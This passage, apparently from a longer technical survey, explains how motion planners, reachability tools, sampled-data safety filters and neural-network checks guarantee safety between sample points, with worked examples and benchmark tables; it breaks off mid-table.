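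Some recent planners rely on smoothness instead. *FACTO* (Feng, Liang and Zheng, 2026) criticizes earlier optimizers for leaving the motion between sparse waypoints uncertified. Its own planner represents each joint's motion as a sum of a few smooth curves, such as cosines, which is meant to filter out the sudden changes that cause trouble between samples. But it enforces obstacle avoidance, joint limits and task requirements only at "a small set of critical time nodes", which the paper considers sufficient in practice. The planner adds nodes near any joint-limit violation it detects, but it can't do this for a violation that falls entirely between nodes.

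A smooth motion can still pass through an obstacle between checks, as the ball did in the first section. One can calculate the maximum speed of a sum of cosines from its coefficients, so FACTO's representation could supply a valid L for each joint. A guarantee would also require a margin or a subdivision scheme in addition to the checks at the nodes.

### TrajOpt and the swept hull

TrajOpt, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2013, tests the space between two waypoints. For a robot link, it uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the link at both waypoints. If the hull comes closer to an obstacle than a chosen safety distance, the path incurs a penalty equal to the shortfall times a weight. The optimizer then solves a series of simplified, convex versions of the problem, each valid near the current path.

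The program can compute distances to the hull without constructing it, because standard distance algorithms only require a shape's farthest point in a given direction. To find this point for the hull, the program compares the link's farthest points in that direction at the start and end of the motion and uses the farther one.

If a link moves in a straight line without turning, the hull is exactly the space it sweeps through. When the link rotates, its points follow arcs, and parts of those arcs can lie outside the hull. The tip of a one-meter arm goes up to 3.8 mm outside the hull if the arm turns 10 degrees between waypoints, and up to 3.4 cm if it turns 30 degrees. In the extreme case, a stick makes half a turn about its center and ends up exactly where it began, so the hull is just the stick, although the motion sweeps out a whole disk.

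According to Merkt and colleagues, TrajOpt's designers analyzed this error and concluded that the safety distance is often large enough to cover it. That is reasonable for a 10-degree turn and a margin of a centimeter or two, but less reasonable as the waypoints get sparser, because the bulge grows with the square of the angle turned between them. The hull also doesn't record when the link is at each position, so the penalty suits static obstacles but not moving ones.

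### A cheap continuous-time collision term

Merkt and colleagues wanted a penalty that covers the motion between waypoints, works with moving obstacles and fits into any general-purpose solver. They apply conservative advancement, which physics engines use to find the time of impact, to every pair of robot link and obstacle. The penalty is zero if the pair does not touch between consecutive waypoints. This takes much less computation than a distance constraint, because the program only has to check for a collision, and calculating an exact distance takes roughly ten times as long.

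It is hard to give the optimizer a reliable direction for moving the robot out of a collision. Conservative advancement stops when the surfaces first touch, and the contact direction at that point is numerically unstable and often a poor choice for separating them. Merkt and colleagues therefore use a formula from electrostatics, treating the obstacle's surface as if it were electrically charged. They add up the potential from all the surface's triangles at the point of contact and use the sum as the penalty. The corresponding electric field gives the optimizer a stable direction away from the obstacle. If the obstacle moves, the calculation uses the position halfway between its start and end positions.

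They compared the new term with a waypoint-only distance constraint and with a penalty based on TrajOpt's swept hull. A plan counted as valid only if it met every constraint and a very dense interpolation found no collision. These are the results with the solver SNOPT, with the average time over ten runs:

| Task | Waypoints only | Swept-hull penalty | Merkt and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
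| Drone and a thin wall | invalid, 0.003 s | invalid, 0.021 s | valid, 0.008 s |
| Seven-joint arm and a thin obstacle | invalid, 3.12 s | valid, 0.10 s | valid, 0.17 s |
| Seven-joint arm reaching into a moving box | invalid, 11.5 s | invalid, 106 s | valid, 7.56 s |
| Mobile robot with an arm | valid, 7.60 s | valid, 0.43 s | valid, 0.40 s |
| Humanoid reaching into a shelf | invalid, 1.62 s | invalid, 3.88 s | valid, 0.90 s |

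They repeated the first four tasks with a second solver, KNITRO. The new term produced a valid plan in three of them, the swept hull in one, and the waypoint-only constraint in none. Across both solvers, the new term succeeded in eight of nine cases and the waypoint-only constraint in one.

"Invalid" can mean a missed collision or a solver that never satisfied its constraints, and the totals do not separate the two. But at least two of the tasks involved missed collisions. The waypoint-only plan for the drone went straight through the wall, and the one for the arm was free of collisions at every waypoint but passed through the obstacle between them. The arm plan also took 18 times as long to find as a good one with the new term.

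The comparison isn't entirely fair to TrajOpt, because it tests TrajOpt's penalty in solvers that TrajOpt doesn't use. Merkt and colleagues note that TrajOpt's own solver can start from a path that collides. Their term usually needs a collision-free starting path, although it solved the first three tasks starting from a path in which the robot stands still. For the humanoid, a sampling-based planner took 2.40 seconds to find the starting path, and the team then ran the optimized motion on NASA's Valkyrie robot.

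The term does not prove that a motion is safe. Conservative advancement finds every collision for the motion it assumes, which here is a straight line or a screw motion (a turn about a fixed axis combined with a slide along it). A link moved by only one joint follows a screw motion, but when several joints turn at once, the real path differs from the assumed one, and the difference grows with the distance between waypoints. The term also leaves out collisions between parts of the same robot, which Merkt and colleagues handled with joint limits and ordinary waypoint checks. The dense interpolation used to certify the plans as valid also checked only sampled points.

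### Bounding how far the robot can move

Zhang and colleagues prove that their plans are free of collisions at every instant. They combine the Lipschitz bound from the first section with the adaptive bisection described there, and build both into the optimizer:

1. Start with a collision-free trajectory and divide its duration into intervals.
2. At the midpoint of each interval, measure the distance from every part of the robot to every nearby obstacle. Add a barrier penalty that keeps this distance above the required minimum.
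3. Calculate a change to the trajectory that lowers the total cost.
4. Before accepting the change, check that each midpoint distance exceeds the required minimum by more than L times half the length of the interval.
5. If the check fails, try a smaller change. If the change is already very small, cut the offending interval in two and try again.

The program accepts only trajectories that pass step 4, so each one it accepts is safe for its whole duration, including those it later improves on. Incremental Potential Contact, the cloth simulation method from the previous section, works on the same principle. When the robot has to get close to an obstacle, the program shortens the intervals there, which also shrinks the margin. In a waypoint planner, the margin would permanently keep the robot away from obstacles.

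The bound L comes from the robot's dimensions, as in the example of the three-link arm. For each joint, the program multiplies the joint's top speed by the reach of the rest of the arm when stretched out straight, then adds up the results for all the joints. The speed limits must also hold at every instant. The trajectories are Bézier curves, whose shape depends on a few control points, and a Bézier curve never leaves the range that its control points span. Its rate of change is another Bézier curve, so limiting a finite number of control points limits the joint speed at all times.

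The usual barrier is the negative logarithm of the distance, but its integral over time stays finite even if the robot passes through contact. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a point crosses a plane at unit speed halfway through a one-second motion. The total penalty is 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, so an optimizer could still return this path. They therefore require a steeper barrier, such as −log(x)/x for a distance x, whose integral becomes infinite as the path approaches contact.

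For comparison, they built a version of the exchange method, a standard way to handle infinitely many constraints. It tests the trajectory at intervals of 0.001, adds a constraint at the deepest collision it finds for each pair of objects, solves the problem again and repeats. They also ran PRM, with time limits of 20 minutes for the first of its two tasks and 240 minutes for the second.

| Task | Motion bounds | Sampled alternative |
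|---|---|---|
| Two arms reach four targets | 5.5 minutes | 33 minutes (exchange method) |
| A swarm of drones crosses paths around an obstacle | 30 minutes | 699 minutes (exchange method) |
| One arm reaches 56 points around a tree-like obstacle | 39 reached, 17 minutes | 46 reached (PRM) |
| A mobile robot reaches 114 points on a bookshelf | 88 reached, 202 minutes | 17 reached (PRM) |

The continuous guarantee added no time in the first two tasks. The motion-bound program subdivides only where it has to, while the exchange method always checks for collisions at its finest resolution and solves a complete optimization problem after every new constraint.

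The optimizer improves its starting path step by step and can get stuck. With the tree-like obstacle, it reached only 16 of the 56 points from its original starting position. That rose to 39 when the team reran it from points it had already reached. PRM explores more widely and did better with six joints, but it fell far behind on the bookshelf, where the robot has 11 degrees of freedom.

In the drone cage, the motion-bound method kept the drone inside, but the exchange method let it out no matter how finely it sampled. The team had switched off the speed limits for this comparison, so the optimizer could always make the drone fast enough to cross the bars between two tests. Finer sampling can prevent this only if the drone's speed is limited.

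The method does extra work mainly because it overestimates L. The calculation assumes that all the joints turn at top speed with the arm stretched out, which rarely happens. Over 1,000 random trajectories of the mobile robot, the calculated bound was on average 3.7 times the highest speed found by dense sampling for the link nearest the base, and 7.8 times for the farthest. As a result, the program cuts intervals that were already safe, and every cut adds penalties to evaluate. Evaluating the objective, which includes these penalties, took 81% of the running time. Zhang and colleagues expect that bounds based on higher derivatives would reduce the number of cuts.

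### Adding up the violation

The integral method puts into practice the condition from the first section that the squared violation must add up to zero over the whole motion. Elango and colleagues keep the running total in one more variable, y, next to the vehicle's position and velocity:

dy/dt = max(0, −g(t))², with y(0) = 0 and y(T) = 0.

The optimizer handles y like any other part of the vehicle's motion. The number of constraints depends on the number of waypoints, not on the number of obstacles or how finely the program follows the motion between waypoints.

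In practice, the program can't require exactly zero violation. This kind of optimizer changes a trajectory based on how each constraint responds to small changes. The violation is squared, and the slope of a square at zero is zero, so a small change to any safe trajectory has no first-order effect on y. The optimizer therefore can't use the constraint to determine which direction is dangerous. This breaks a condition that the solver's theory depends on, so Elango and colleagues let y grow by a small amount ε between each pair of neighboring waypoints.

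That tolerance permits a small violation. If g changes by at most L per second, a dip to a depth D below zero takes at least D/L seconds each way, as in the first section. Even if the deepest point falls right at a waypoint, so that only one side of the dip counts towards that stretch, the dip adds at least D³/(3L) to y. A total of no more than ε therefore means that D is at most the cube root of 3Lε. Elango and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound:

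D ≤ (4Lε)^(1/3),

as long as ε is small enough for the dip to fit between two waypoints.

The cube root makes the bound shrink slowly. If g is a distance in meters that changes by at most 1 m/s, a tolerance of 0.0001 allows a violation of up to 7.4 cm. Reducing that to 7.4 mm requires a tolerance a thousand times smaller. Actual violations can be much smaller than the bound. In a test with moving obstacles, Elango and colleagues found that an ε of about 0.0001 kept the violation below 1%.

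The program can also remove the permitted violation by requiring g to stay above D instead of above zero. A violation of this stricter rule by at most D still leaves g nonnegative. This works only if L is correct and the computed integral is accurate.

Elango and colleagues compared the method with an optimizer that enforced the limits only at the waypoints:

- For a vehicle avoiding static obstacles, the waypoint-only plan had a cost of 5.06, compared with 47.91 for the integral method. It achieved this by letting the acceleration fall below its required minimum between waypoints.
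- For a rocket landing with full rotation, the costs were 170.1 kg and 180.5 kg. The waypoint-only plan broke the limits on thrust and tilt.
- For a simpler rocket model, the fuel use was 351 kg and 352.4 kg, and the waypoint-only plan broke the limit on the angle of approach.

With moving obstacles, the waypoint-only optimizer found no physically meaningful plan on the same set of waypoints, because the waypoints were too far apart to capture the obstacles' motion. The integral method is fast enough to run on board a vehicle. Its compiled code averaged 59 ms for obstacle avoidance and 43 ms for the rocket landing with rotation.

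Violations between waypoints can be large even in a carefully modeled system. In *Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment*, Kim, Kamath and colleagues (2024) planned roughly the last ten minutes of an airliner's flight and limited its roll to 15 degrees. When they enforced the limit only at the waypoints, the plan met it at every waypoint, but the aircraft rolled past 30 degrees between the first two. With the integral constraint, roll and pitch stayed within their limits for the whole flight. Kim and colleagues applied the integral only to these two angles because violating their limits had led to especially erratic motion. Their formula requires the total violation to be exactly zero, but the program adds slack variables and stops once these are below a tolerance, so it too permits a tiny violation.

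The method has since spread to other problems. *Continuous-Time Estimation-Aware Optimal Control of Mobile Sensors for Target Tracking* (States, Umashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for vehicles that move around to locate a target. Such vehicles often get the best measurements from aggressive maneuvers close to their limits, where waypoint-only checks are least reliable. In one example, a drone has to stay at least one unit of distance away from a ground vehicle. The plan has just five waypoints over ten seconds, and the drone can fly at up to four units per second, so it could cover ten units between waypoints, five times the width of the forbidden zone. A standard solver that enforced the limits only at the waypoints broke them in between, while the integral method kept to them within numerical precision. The paper does not compare computing times.

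### Regions certified in advance

A planner can also prove that whole regions are free of collisions before it looks for a path. If such a region is convex, the straight line between any two points in it stays inside, so the planner only has to check that both ends of a segment lie in the region. Likewise, a Bézier curve stays inside if all its control points do. Neither check relies on sampling points along the path, so the planner doesn't have to choose a resolution and can't miss a collision between samples.

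When the planner treats a drone as a ball, the regions are parts of ordinary space. Merkt and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Deits and Tedrake that divides the free space around a quadrotor into convex regions and then chooses the best route through them. For a robot arm, the regions have to lie in the space of joint angles. A simple box on a table becomes a complicated curved shape in that space, which makes it much harder to prove that a region avoids the box.

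Amice and colleagues, whose 2022 method Zhang and colleagues summarize, turn this into an algebra problem: they ask whether certain polynomials stay positive throughout the region. A one-joint arm shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a link one meter long is raised by an angle θ from the horizontal, under a ceiling 0.9 m above the joint. The height of the tip is sin θ. With s = tan(θ/2), this equals 2s/(1 + s²), so the tip stays below the ceiling whenever

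0.9s² − 2s + 0.9 > 0.

For s between 0 and 0.5, one can prove this by rewriting the left side as

0.9(s − 0.5)² + 1.1(0.5 − s) + 0.125.

The square is never negative, the middle term is never negative as long as s is at most 0.5, and the last term is positive. This proves that the tip is safe at every angle from zero to 53 degrees without testing any individual angle. With a real arm, the polynomials involve many joints, and a computer has to search for the proof.

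Marcucci and colleagues, also in 2022, showed how to find the best trajectory through a collection of convex regions. Zhang and colleagues credit this approach with guaranteeing safety and the best possible path within the regions, which their own optimizer can't do because it may get stuck. But they object that finding the regions takes a lot of computation in advance. If someone moves the furniture, the planner has to check the affected regions again. And since the regions may not cover all the free space, the planner can fail to find a path that exists, especially through narrow passages.

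## How does reachability analysis cover the time between steps?

Engineers often have to check systems whose motion they can't fully control, for example because gusts push an aircraft off course or a sensor measures its position only roughly. Simulating many runs misses the starting states and gusts that nobody tried, as well as the moments between time steps. Reachability analysis covers these gaps by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in during a time interval, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed disturbance. If this set contains no unsafe states, no allowed run can reach one during that interval.

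For many types of systems, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, 2021). Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones.

### The first interval

The simplest case is a linear system, x′ = Ax. Here x lists the numbers that describe the state, such as the position and velocity of a mass on a spring, and the fixed matrix A turns the state into its rate of change. A system that starts at x₀ is at e^(Ah)x₀ after h seconds, where e^(Ah) stands for the matrix I + Ah + A²h²/2 + …. To cover every moment from 0 to h for a whole set of starting states X₀, a tool can do the following:

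1. Multiply every state in X₀ by e^(Ah). This gives the exact reachable set at time h.
2. Take the convex hull of X₀ and this second set.
3. Enlarge the hull in every direction by (e^(‖A‖h) − 1 − ‖A‖h)R. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and R is the largest distance of any starting state from the origin.

Most trajectories curve away from the straight line between their endpoints, so without the third step the method is unsound, as TrajOpt's swept hull is. Suppose a point moves around a circle of radius 1 at one radian per second, so that ‖A‖ = 1. It starts 0.05 radians below the horizontal axis and, with h = 0.1, ends 0.05 radians above it. The hull is a vertical line segment at x = 0.99875, so a checker that used only the hull would certify that the point never goes past x = 0.999, even though it reaches x = 1 halfway through the time step.

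The size of the enlargement comes from subtracting the straight line from the trajectory, which cancels the constant and linear terms of the series. Each remaining term, from the square onward, is at most ‖A‖ᵏhᵏR/k!, and these bounds add up to the formula in step 3. With ‖A‖ = 1 and h = 0.1, the factor is about 0.0052. The circle bulges only 0.00125 beyond the hull, so the enlargement is about four times as large as necessary. For short steps, the enlargement is close to ‖A‖²h²R/2, which is four times the curvature margin Mh²/8 from the first section, with M = ‖A‖²R.

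*Conservative Time Discretization*, a 2021 review of methods for this first interval, compares several ways to make the enlargement smaller. The version in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) calculates a separate amount for each coordinate. In the circle example, it adds 0.0050 horizontally but only 0.0004 vertically. It also enlarges only the end set before taking the hull, which is enough because the trajectory's distance from the straight line at time t is at most t/h of the full amount.

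### Moving the set forward

Every state the system can reach during the second interval is a state from the first interval, h seconds later. The tool can therefore multiply the whole first set by e^(Ah) to cover the second interval, multiply again to cover the third, and so on. The resulting chain of sets is called a flowpipe. Without disturbances, the tool has to enlarge only the first set, as *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) notes, because multiplying by e^(Ah) introduces no further error. With disturbances, it adds another small set at every step to cover every effect they could have in h seconds. If the matrix A changes over time, the tool has to enlarge the set at every step. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) does this with the same exponential formula and proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where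 N is the number of steps.

Some tools can also run in discrete time, where they omit the enlargement but still cover every starting state. According to *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018), the result covers the time steps but not necessarily the time between them, and it assumes that inputs stay constant during each step.

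A computer also has to store each set in some fixed form, and a poor choice can ruin the result. Suppose a tool stores a small square of states as a box with horizontal and vertical sides. In the circle example, the square turns by 0.1 radians per step, so the tool has to draw a new upright box around the tilted one. Each new box is 9.5% wider than the last. After one full turn, about 63 steps, the box is 300 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has returned to where it began. This buildup, called the wrapping effect, gets worse with smaller steps. With steps of 0.01 radians, the box grows about 500-fold per turn.

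Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, used a shape that avoids this problem. A zonotope consists of a center c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p called generators. It contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, with each α between −1 and 1.

A square has two generators, one for each direction. To rotate or stretch a zonotope, the tool multiplies the center and each generator by the matrix, so a rotated square remains a square. To add the set of possible disturbances, it adds the centers and joins the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact, and they are fast even in high dimensions because the tool works with generators instead of corners, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners but only ten generators.

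The list grows with every disturbance the tool adds, so after N steps the total memory and computing time are proportional to N². A tool can replace a long list with a shorter one that describes a slightly larger set, but this brings the wrapping effect back. For linear systems with a fixed A, Althoff, Frehse and Girard describe a method that tracks the starting states and the disturbances separately. At each step, the tool multiplies only two sets by e^(Ah): the set from the starting states and the newest disturbance set. Neither gets more complicated. The tool adds the disturbance sets to a running total that it never multiplies again, so memory and computing time grow only in proportion to N, and the result is just as accurate.

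Newer shapes can also follow the curve of a trajectory. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) points out that a hull with a correction is accurate only for short steps. A polynomial zonotope multiplies the α's together and raises them to powers, so it can curve. In one three-variable example, a single polynomial zonotope covers all five seconds of motion.

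### When a warning is spurious

If an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe states, the system may be unsafe, or the set may be too large. Suppose the point on the circle must not go past 1.003. With a step of 0.1, the enlarged hull reaches 1.0039, so the tool issues a warning. With a step of 0.05, it reaches only 1.0013, which proves the motion is safe and the first warning was false.

A warning that persists at smaller steps might still be spurious. Confirming it requires either finding an actual run that breaks the rule or computing an under-approximation, a set that contains only reachable states, and showing that it includes an unsafe state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes both a confirmed and an unconfirmed violation in a benchmark where one spacecraft approaches another. The original version limited the speed near the target to 0.05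 m/s. A counterexample showed that the spacecraft can exceed this limit, so the organizers relaxed it to 0.055 m/s. In another version, the spacecraft aborts its approach after 260 minutes, and the organizers call this version only "presumably unsafe".

A proof of safety also depends on the model. If the real wind is stronger than the disturbance set allows, the real aircraft can leave the flowpipe. Althoff, Frehse and Girard describe conformance checking, in which engineers test whether the model's reachable sets contain the recorded behavior of the real system. As with the estimated Lipschitz bounds in the first section, recordings can show that a model is too narrow but can't prove that it is wide enough.

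### Linear systems in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems without ranking them. Two tools entered the 2026 category for linear systems: CORA, which is written in MATLAB, and JuliaReach, written in Julia. JuliaReach also ran many of the problems in discrete time. These are some of the computing times, in seconds:

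| Problem | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach | JuliaReach, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| The same block in finer detail | 125,000 | 1,193 | no result | 3,180 |
| Vibrating beam under a varying load | 2,000 | 68 | 869 | 6.5 |
| Gears that collide as they mesh | 4 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 16.6 |
| Car brake with a digital controller | 4 and a clock | 22.7 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

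Neither tool solved a version of the heat problem with a million variables.

Covering the time between steps can take a lot of computation, as the beam problem shows. The problem spans one hundredth of a second. JuliaReach needed steps of one billionth of a second, ten million in all, to keep the over-approximation small enough. In discrete time, it took about 10,000 steps and finished 133 times faster, but the discrete-time problem is easier because it ignores the motion between steps and any change in the load during a step. CORA covered the whole interval in 68 seconds, so much of JuliaReach's extra computing time comes from its method rather than from covering the time between steps.

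In the gear and brake problems, the continuous-time analysis, which covers the time between steps, took less time than the discrete-time analysis. The discrete-time runs had to use short steps, while the continuous-time runs could use steps eight times as long for the gears and 20 times as long for the brake.

Developers often tune their tools for problems they know in advance, so the competition also generates random systems on the test server. Unsafe regions are placed at the edge of a computed reachable set, so a tool that over-approximates too much will produce a false warning. CORA selected its settings automatically and solved a system with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds. JuliaReach started with a step of 0.01, halved it after every inconclusive result and stopped below 0.00001. It solved a 50-variable system in 15 seconds but recorded no result for systems with 500 or more. Althoff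 and colleagues consider this test the best available guide to how the tools perform for ordinary users.

### Taylor models for nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, no single matrix moves every state forward, and the reachable set may bend into a shape that a convex set fits poorly. One solution is a Taylor model, a polynomial that approximates the motion plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the error. The polynomial depends on both time and the starting state, so it preserves information about which starting states lead where, which a plain box would lose.

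The tool has to prove that the remainder is large enough. Consider x′ = x² with x(0) = 1, whose exact solution, 1/(1 − t), becomes infinite at t = 1. For the first 0.1 seconds, a tool might use the polynomial 1 + t and guess that the true solution lies at most 0.01 above it. To test this, it rewrites the equation as

x(t) = 1 + ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds

and puts the whole guessed range into the right-hand side. The result goes up to 0.0124 above 1 + t, outside the guess, so the test fails. With a guess of 0.015, the result goes up to only 0.0135. Because the output now fits inside the guess, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too. (It is actually 0.0111 above 1 + t at the end of the step.) If larger guesses keep failing, the tool shortens the step.

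*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how JuliaReach does this. It first computes a polynomial without any guarantee and chooses a step length from the last two coefficients. It then repeats the calculation with intervals and adjusts the remainder or the step until the test succeeds. The intervals also cover rounding errors.

Six tools took part in the nonlinear category, and their results vary far more than those for linear systems. One problem models seven quantities in an enzyme system that settles towards an equilibrium. When each quantity could start within 0.01 of its nominal value, the tool DynIbex took 12 seconds and computed a final range 0.01 wide for one of the quantities. When the starting values could vary by 0.1, it took 1,820 seconds, even after splitting the starting set into 64 pieces, and the range was 2.07 wide.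 For the same starting values, JuliaReach took 0.9 seconds and computed a range 0.031 wide. Since JuliaReach's range also covers every possible run, at least 98% of the width that DynIbex computed is excess.

Another problem involves two coupled oscillators with an uncertain connection strength. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds. CORA took 571 seconds and had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and add artificial boundaries to shrink the set along the way. Without these steps, the over-approximation would have "exploded in size", and CORA would in effect have warned about almost everything. DynIbex took 1,028 seconds, and Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time.

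A fast result may also rest on narrower assumptions. In a traffic problem, the tools had to show that a controlled car avoids other vehicles and stays on the road despite disturbances and measurement errors. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, CORA 152 and DynIbex 573. However, JuliaReach assumed that each disturbance stays constant throughout the run, while the problem allows it to change at any time. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate category for systems with neural-network controllers, which covers four tools and 12 problems.

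### Switching events

Many systems switch from one set of equations to another, such as when a thermostat turns on, gears collide or a spacecraft aborts its approach. Engineers call these hybrid systems, and the condition that triggers a switch is called a guard. If a simulator steps over a guard, like those that missed events in the first section, it continues with the wrong equations, so everything it computes after the missed switch may be wrong.

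A flowpipe can't step over a guard in this way, because if any run meets the guard during an interval, the set for that interval overlaps the guard. The tool computes the overlap and follows the switched system from there. It also continues with the original equations for runs that might not have switched.

One of the competition's problems is designed to make this difficult. Its predator-prey model moves in a loop around an equilibrium, with a circular guard at the center. All runs cross the bottom of the circle, and some also cut briefly through the top while others pass just outside it. A correct result must therefore include runs with two crossings and runs with four. Four tools did this, taking from 1.6 seconds (JuliaReach) to 81 seconds (Ariadne).

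Reachability analysis is harder when the time of a switch is uncertain. For the linear spacecraft problem, CORA took 11 seconds to prove that the spacecraft avoids its target if it aborts after exactly 120 minutes, and 239 seconds if it can abort at any time in the first four hours. JuliaReach took 1.2 seconds for the first case but had no result for the second. In the nonlinear version, Ariadne failed because the uncertain switching time created a huge number of separate sets, which it could not merge.

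A flowpipe normally covers a limited time, but it can sometimes be used to cover all later times too. For three vehicles that drive in a line and may lose radio contact, the tool CORA computed the reachable set up to 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1% and checked that the system later returned inside it. From then on, the system can only repeat behavior that CORA has already covered. This took 162 seconds and proved that the vehicles keep their distance indefinitely.

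### A safety filter that acts every T seconds

The brake in the competition has a digital controller that reads the brake's position every 0.1 milliseconds and holds its command constant between readings. Reachability tools can check such a controller after it is designed, whereas a safety filter has to choose a safe command while the system is running. The filter changes the main controller's command as little as possible to satisfy a safety rule.

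The rule often comes from a control barrier function, which is a safety margin g whose rate of decrease the filter limits. The closer g gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. Suppose an object moves along a line at a speed u that the filter can set directly, so x′ = u, and it must stay at x ≤ 1. With g = 1 − x, the rule is

u ≤ k(1 − x)

for some constant k. If the filter updates u continuously, g can't shrink faster than e^(−kt), so it never reaches zero.

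If the filter measures x only every T seconds and holds u in between, the object can travel up to kT(1 − x) before the next measurement, which takes it past the limit when kT is more than 1. With k = 5 and T = 0.3, the filter allows an object at 0.8 to move at speed 1, so it can reach 1.1 before the filter acts again. The filter applied its rule correctly at 0.8, but the same speed was too high by the time the object reached 0.9. Measuring more often would help only if the filter could also change the speed more often.

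In this example, choosing k no larger than 1/T solves the problem. In general, the effect of a held command on g changes as the system moves, so the filter needs a margin as well. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Joseph Breeden, Kunal Garg and Dimitra Panagou compare four margins by what they call the physical margin, the distance from the real limit at which the filter stops the system from getting any closer.

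The two simplest margins multiply the sensitivity of the rule by a bound on how far the state can move in T seconds. The older one uses an exponential bound, and the newer one uses top speed times T. If the object on the line has a top speed of 1 m/s and the filter acts ten times a second, the newer margin stops it 10 cm short of the limit. A third margin uses the largest change in the rule over the states the system can reach before the next update.

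The fourth margin limits the curvature of g instead. If η bounds how strongly g can curve downward while the filter holds its command, then τ seconds after a measurement g is at least g + g′τ − ητ²/2, where g and g′ are the values at the measurement. The filter requires

g′ ≥ −(γ/T)g + Tη/2,

with γ between 0 and 1. Substituting this gives a lower bound of (1 − γτ/T)g + ητ(T − τ)/2, which is nonnegative for every τ up to T. The system therefore stays safe between updates as well as at them. For the object on the line, g has no curvature while u is constant, so η is zero and the rule reduces to u ≤ (γ/T)(1 − x). This is the condition kT ≤ 1 again, with no extra distance from the limit.

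Breeden and colleagues calculated the physical margins for a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle of radius 10 at speeds of up to 5. These are the smallest values each method can achieve with a single margin for all states, in the simulation's own units:

| Basis of the margin | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound on movement | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
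| Top speed times T | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Change over reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Curvature of g | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

All four margins are mathematically valid, but at T = 0.1 the first would keep the vehicle farther from the obstacle than any real space allows. Updating ten times as often shrinks the second and third margins tenfold and the fourth a hundredfold. In simulations with T = 0.1, the vehicle turned away from its target under the first two methods. When the team added a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through only with the curvature margin.

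A margin can also leave the filter with no permissible command. Breeden and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the curvature margin if the system always has some command that satisfies the continuous rule with room to spare and T is short enough. T has to be shorter when there is less room to spare or the curvature is stronger. The filter also needs a valid η, which requires a bound on the set of states the system can reach before the next update. For the vehicle, they computed this set exactly. For a rotating spacecraft, that took too much computation during operation, so they used a larger ball that contains the set.

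Other methods have different drawbacks. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) bases its safe set on a backup controller that also holds each command until the next update. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations. It proves that, under certain conditions, the system stays within a slightly expanded safe set if the error from holding commands is small enough. Sampling often keeps that error small. An engineer who can't accept any violation could start with a smaller safe set, which again reduces the usable space.

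*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a model to predict g at the next update and requires the predicted value to satisfy the safety limit by a margin. This guarantees safety at all times, including between updates. It also works when a command affects g only indirectly, as when a driver controls a car's acceleration but the limit applies to its position. But the margin is proportional to T, so updating ten times as often makes it only ten times smaller.

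## Can tests at chosen inputs vouch for a whole range?

For a neural network, the sample points are inputs instead of moments in time. Many networks consist of simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Three of them are enough to hide a violation between tests:

f(x) = 25·[ReLU(x − 0.51) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.59)].

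Up to x = 0.51, all three units return zero. Between 0.51 and 0.55, only the first unit is on, and the output climbs to 1. The second unit turns on at 0.55 with twice the weight and brings the output back to zero at 0.59, where the third turns on and keeps it there. Suppose the output must stay below 0.5. A checker that tests x from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gets zero all eleven times and passes the network, although the network breaks the rule for every x from 0.53 to 0.57.

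The eleven tests can still prove something if the checker has a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how steep the function can be, which can be calculated from the network's weights. The steepest slope here is 25 and no input is more than 0.05 from a test, so the output never exceeds 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. That doesn't prove the output stays within a limit of 0.5, but it would be enough for a limit of 2. In a large network the steepest slope is hard to find, because the effects of different units partly cancel. A quick method ignores the signs of these effects and adds their sizes, which here gives 25 + 50 + 25 = 100. With that bound, the eleven tests prove only that the output stays at or below 5.

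### Bounding the output over an interval

Interval arithmetic, which collision tests apply to ranges of time and position, also works on a range of network inputs. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.09, the second's between 0 and 0.05, and the third's between 0 and 0.01. The network's output is therefore at most 25 × (0.09 − 0 + 0.01) = 2.5 and at least 25 × (0 − 0.10 + 0) = −2.5.

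The true range is 0 to 1. The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the three units as independent. Its upper bound combines the first and third units' values at x = 0.6 with the second unit's value at x = 0.5, and no single input produces all three. Splitting the interval into equal pieces reduces this error:

| Pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
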